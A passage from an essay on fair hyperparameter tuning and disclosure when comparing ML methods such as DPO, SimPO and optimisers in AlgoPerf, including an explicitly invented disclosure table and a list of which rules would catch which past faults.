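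The organisers then tried 100 random settings for each of four optimisers, scoring them by the time allowed divided by the time needed. They projected finishing times for runs that had not reached the target. With one configuration for all nine tasks, NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, scored 0.99 and Muon scored 0.93. When each task used its own best setting, NAdamW scored 1.51 and Muon scored 1.97. A third optimiser, DiLoCo, had the highest expected score for searches of up to five tries, because it rarely failed badly. Which optimiser was best therefore depended on the tuning budget and on whether users could tune for each task.

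### What counts as an equal budget

Equal numbers of tries are the easiest to check, but they give a method with more settings a coarser search. With 48 tries, DPO can cover six learning rates and eight values of $\beta$, while a method with a third setting might cover only three learning rates, four values of $\beta$ and four of the extra setting. This is fair when comparing what a user will get from 48 tries, since the user would face the same limit, but unfair when comparing how good the methods can be.

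Giving every method equal computing time makes sense for a user with a fixed budget, but it favours methods that need little compute. Under this rule, a method that takes as much compute to run as PPO might never get the tuning it needs. Dodge and colleagues found that the best way of using a pretrained text representation depended on the time available, with different methods performing best at two hours, one day and ten days.

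Expert time is the hardest to equalise. *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms* (Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet, 2017) lists the programmer's skill, the computer and the programming language among the outside factors that can distort a benchmark. A few hours of advice from a method's inventor may help more than dozens of tries. The SimPO team got such advice for KTO and CPO. AlgoPerf gets expert input by having teams enter their own algorithms, but most papers cannot do that for every baseline. They could at least state who tuned each baseline and whether its inventors checked the settings.

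One argument for unequal tuning budgets is that established methods have already been tuned. Other researchers have spent years finding good hyperparameter values for DPO, so giving DPO and a new method 48 tries each gives DPO the larger total budget. *Show Your Work* similarly points out that nobody can measure how much past experience has narrowed the search for a popular method. The argument for unequal budgets is fair when the baseline's recipe comes from the same model, data and batch size.

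In the cases from this field, inherited settings often hurt the baseline. The learning rate that the PiSSA paper inherited from full fine-tuning was far too low for LoRA. DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 was more than 30 times the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B. Past experience justifies including the usual setting in a baseline's search, but not trying only that setting.

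Giving the baseline at least as much tuning as the new method makes much of the argument unnecessary. Dodge and colleagues point out that a method that wins with the smaller tuning budget would still win if its budget grew, but a win with the larger budget could be due to either the method or the tuning. The lead of the pairwise losses over the pointwise ones passes that test, but SimPO's 2024 lead over DPO does not.

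### Code, configurations and answers

Shared code removes one source of unfairness, because every method uses the same data loading, answer extraction and training loop. But it also gives every method the same bugs, such as the sampler fault in Li's framework. A shared bug can make all the scores wrong, but it is less likely to change the ranking than a bug that affects only one method, as in the LUFFY comparison, where only the baseline's software had bugs.

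Finding such a bug usually takes a second, independent implementation. The AlgoPerf organisers built each task in two frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, and had to track down many small differences between them, such as different defaults for starting weights and different versions of a common activation function. Before the organisers adopted newer PyTorch features, speeds differed by as much as 60%. Building each task twice did not expose every fault. The 2026 round corrected an error in the original Schedule-Free AdamW entry itself, rather than in the shared task code. The entry tested the model with one set of weights but used internal averages gathered with another.

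A second implementation doesn't have to cover the whole paper. Limozin and colleagues found the problem by running just one SFT recipe in two training programs.

Readers can use released configuration files to answer narrower questions. For example, a single file could show whether the DeepSpeed bug affected ReLIFT's baseline. Li printed the settings used for SimPO, so one comparison with the SimPO paper was enough to refute Li's claim that they were the published defaults.

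Publishing a model's answer to each test question lets readers check the scoring. With the answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a reader could have counted how many MATH-500 responses lacked a readable final answer, and rescored them with a different extraction program. The answers also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models each solve about half of the 500 problems and one leads by a percentage point. If a reader has only the two totals and treats them as independent, the lead has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the answers show that only 49 problems were solved by one model and not the other, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The files are small, but publishing them may help later models memorise the solutions, so a team may prefer to release only a record of which questions each model got right.

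### A minimal disclosure table

Most of this information would fit in a short table beside the scores. That table should describe the baselines in as much detail as the new method, though neither conference form requires this. The example below uses the invented comparison of DPO and NewPO. Its first column of entries describes DPO in the original comparison, and the other columns describe a revised comparison.

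| | DPO, original | DPO, revised | NewPO-A and B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | Own runs; instructions score copied | Own runs | Own runs |
| Search range | 3 learning rates, $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$; β fixed at 0.1 | 6 learning rates, $10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$; 8 values of β, 0.001 to 0.3 | 3 learning rates, $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$; 4 values of β, 0.01 to 0.3; 4 margins, 0.5 to 2 |
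| Tries | 3 | 48 | 48 each |
| Selection data | Test benchmarks | Validation set | Validation set |
| Final settings | Rate $10^{-6}$, β 0.1 | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$, β 0.01 | A: rate $5\times10^{-7}$, β 0.1, margin 1; B: rate $5\times10^{-7}$, β 0.03, margin 1.5 |
| Seeds for the final score | 1, reused from the search | 5 new | 5 new each |
| Software | Not recorded | Trainer 2.3 | Trainer 2.3 |
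| Variants tried | 1 | 1 | 5, of which 2 reported |

The original column would have warned a careful reader, not least because DPO's chosen learning rate was the highest on the list. These are the revised scores, again invented:

| | Maths | Instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.3 | 60.1 | 22.4 |
| DPO | **53.4** | **63.4** | 32.0 |
| NewPO-A | **53.1** | **62.9** | **34.6** |
| NewPO-B | **53.0** | **63.9** | 31.6 |

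Each trained model's score is an average over five seeds, with a standard error of 0.45 points. Bold marks the highest score in a column and every score less than 2.4 points below it. A difference of 2.4 points is the smallest that is significant at the 5% level after correcting for nine comparisons (three pairs of trained models on three benchmarks). The standard errors cover differences between training runs but not the choice of test questions.

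The original claim was that NewPO beat DPO on all three benchmarks. The revised claim is that NewPO-A beats DPO by 2.6 points on chat and that the experiment found no clear difference on the other two. The revised claim is about a single version, which a user can train from the settings in the table.

The number of variants should have its own row because the other rows don't show it. Trying five variants gave NewPO a larger search overall than DPO, even though each reported variant had the same 48 tries as DPO.

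### Which rule finds which fault

No single rule would have exposed every fault in the earlier cases, and some popular remedies would have missed them entirely.

| Fault | What would have exposed it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA and PiSSA compared at one learning rate | Search range and number of tries | Error bars |
| DPO's range of β too high in the SimPO paper | Final settings at the edge of the range | Equal numbers of tries |
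| SimPO run with DPO's β in Li's study | Final settings, checked against the SimPO paper | More seeds |
| Seeds that changed nothing in Li's study | A separate score for each seed | The number of seeds alone |
| Bugs in the SFT baseline for LUFFY | A second implementation | A full list of settings |
| Starting model scored too low before RL | Answers to each question, several prompts | A tuning curve |
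| SimPO scores copied into the RMiPO paper | Source of each score | Final settings |
| AdamW ranked under the name AdEMAMix | Final settings, checked against the length of training | A fixed tuning budget |

Running more seeds, which reviewers often request, would have helped little with most of these faults, because five runs of a badly tuned baseline only give a more precise estimate of its badly tuned score. Extra seeds matter most once the settings are reasonable and the remaining lead is small, as in the comparison of ORPO with DPO.

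Several of the entries also depend on a reader checking the disclosed values. Li disclosed SimPO's $\beta$, and the AdEMAMix entry included its 500,000 steps, but a reader had to know the normal values to notice a problem. A disclosure table would be more useful if authors added the setting each method's inventors recommend and explained any large departure from it.

### The cost to small groups

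Fixed tuning rules are the most expensive remedy. In the first AlgoPerf competition, scoring one entry with outside tuning took an average of 3,469 hours on an eight-GPU machine. Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed reducing the five repetitions to three, which would save 40%, and shortening the time limits. Even with these cuts, a university group could not pay for such scoring for every paper. A shared competition whose organisers pay for the runs, as AlgoPerf's did, makes more sense.

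The disclosure table takes almost no work, since the authors already know what belongs in it. A tuning curve needs no new runs if they have kept the scores from their searches. Retraining two finalists with five new seeds each adds ten runs, which would have taken about three GPU-hours on the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Li's study. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same ten runs could take more compute than the rest of the project, in which case authors can fairly answer "no" on error bars and give the reason.

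Small groups can also match the budgets by scaling down the new method's search instead of extending the baseline's. If a group has tried 48 settings of its own method but has compute for only 12 of DPO, it can use the tuning curve to estimate the best score its method would reach with 12 tries, and compare that with DPO's best. This requires no further training, and the claim then applies to users who can run 12 tries.
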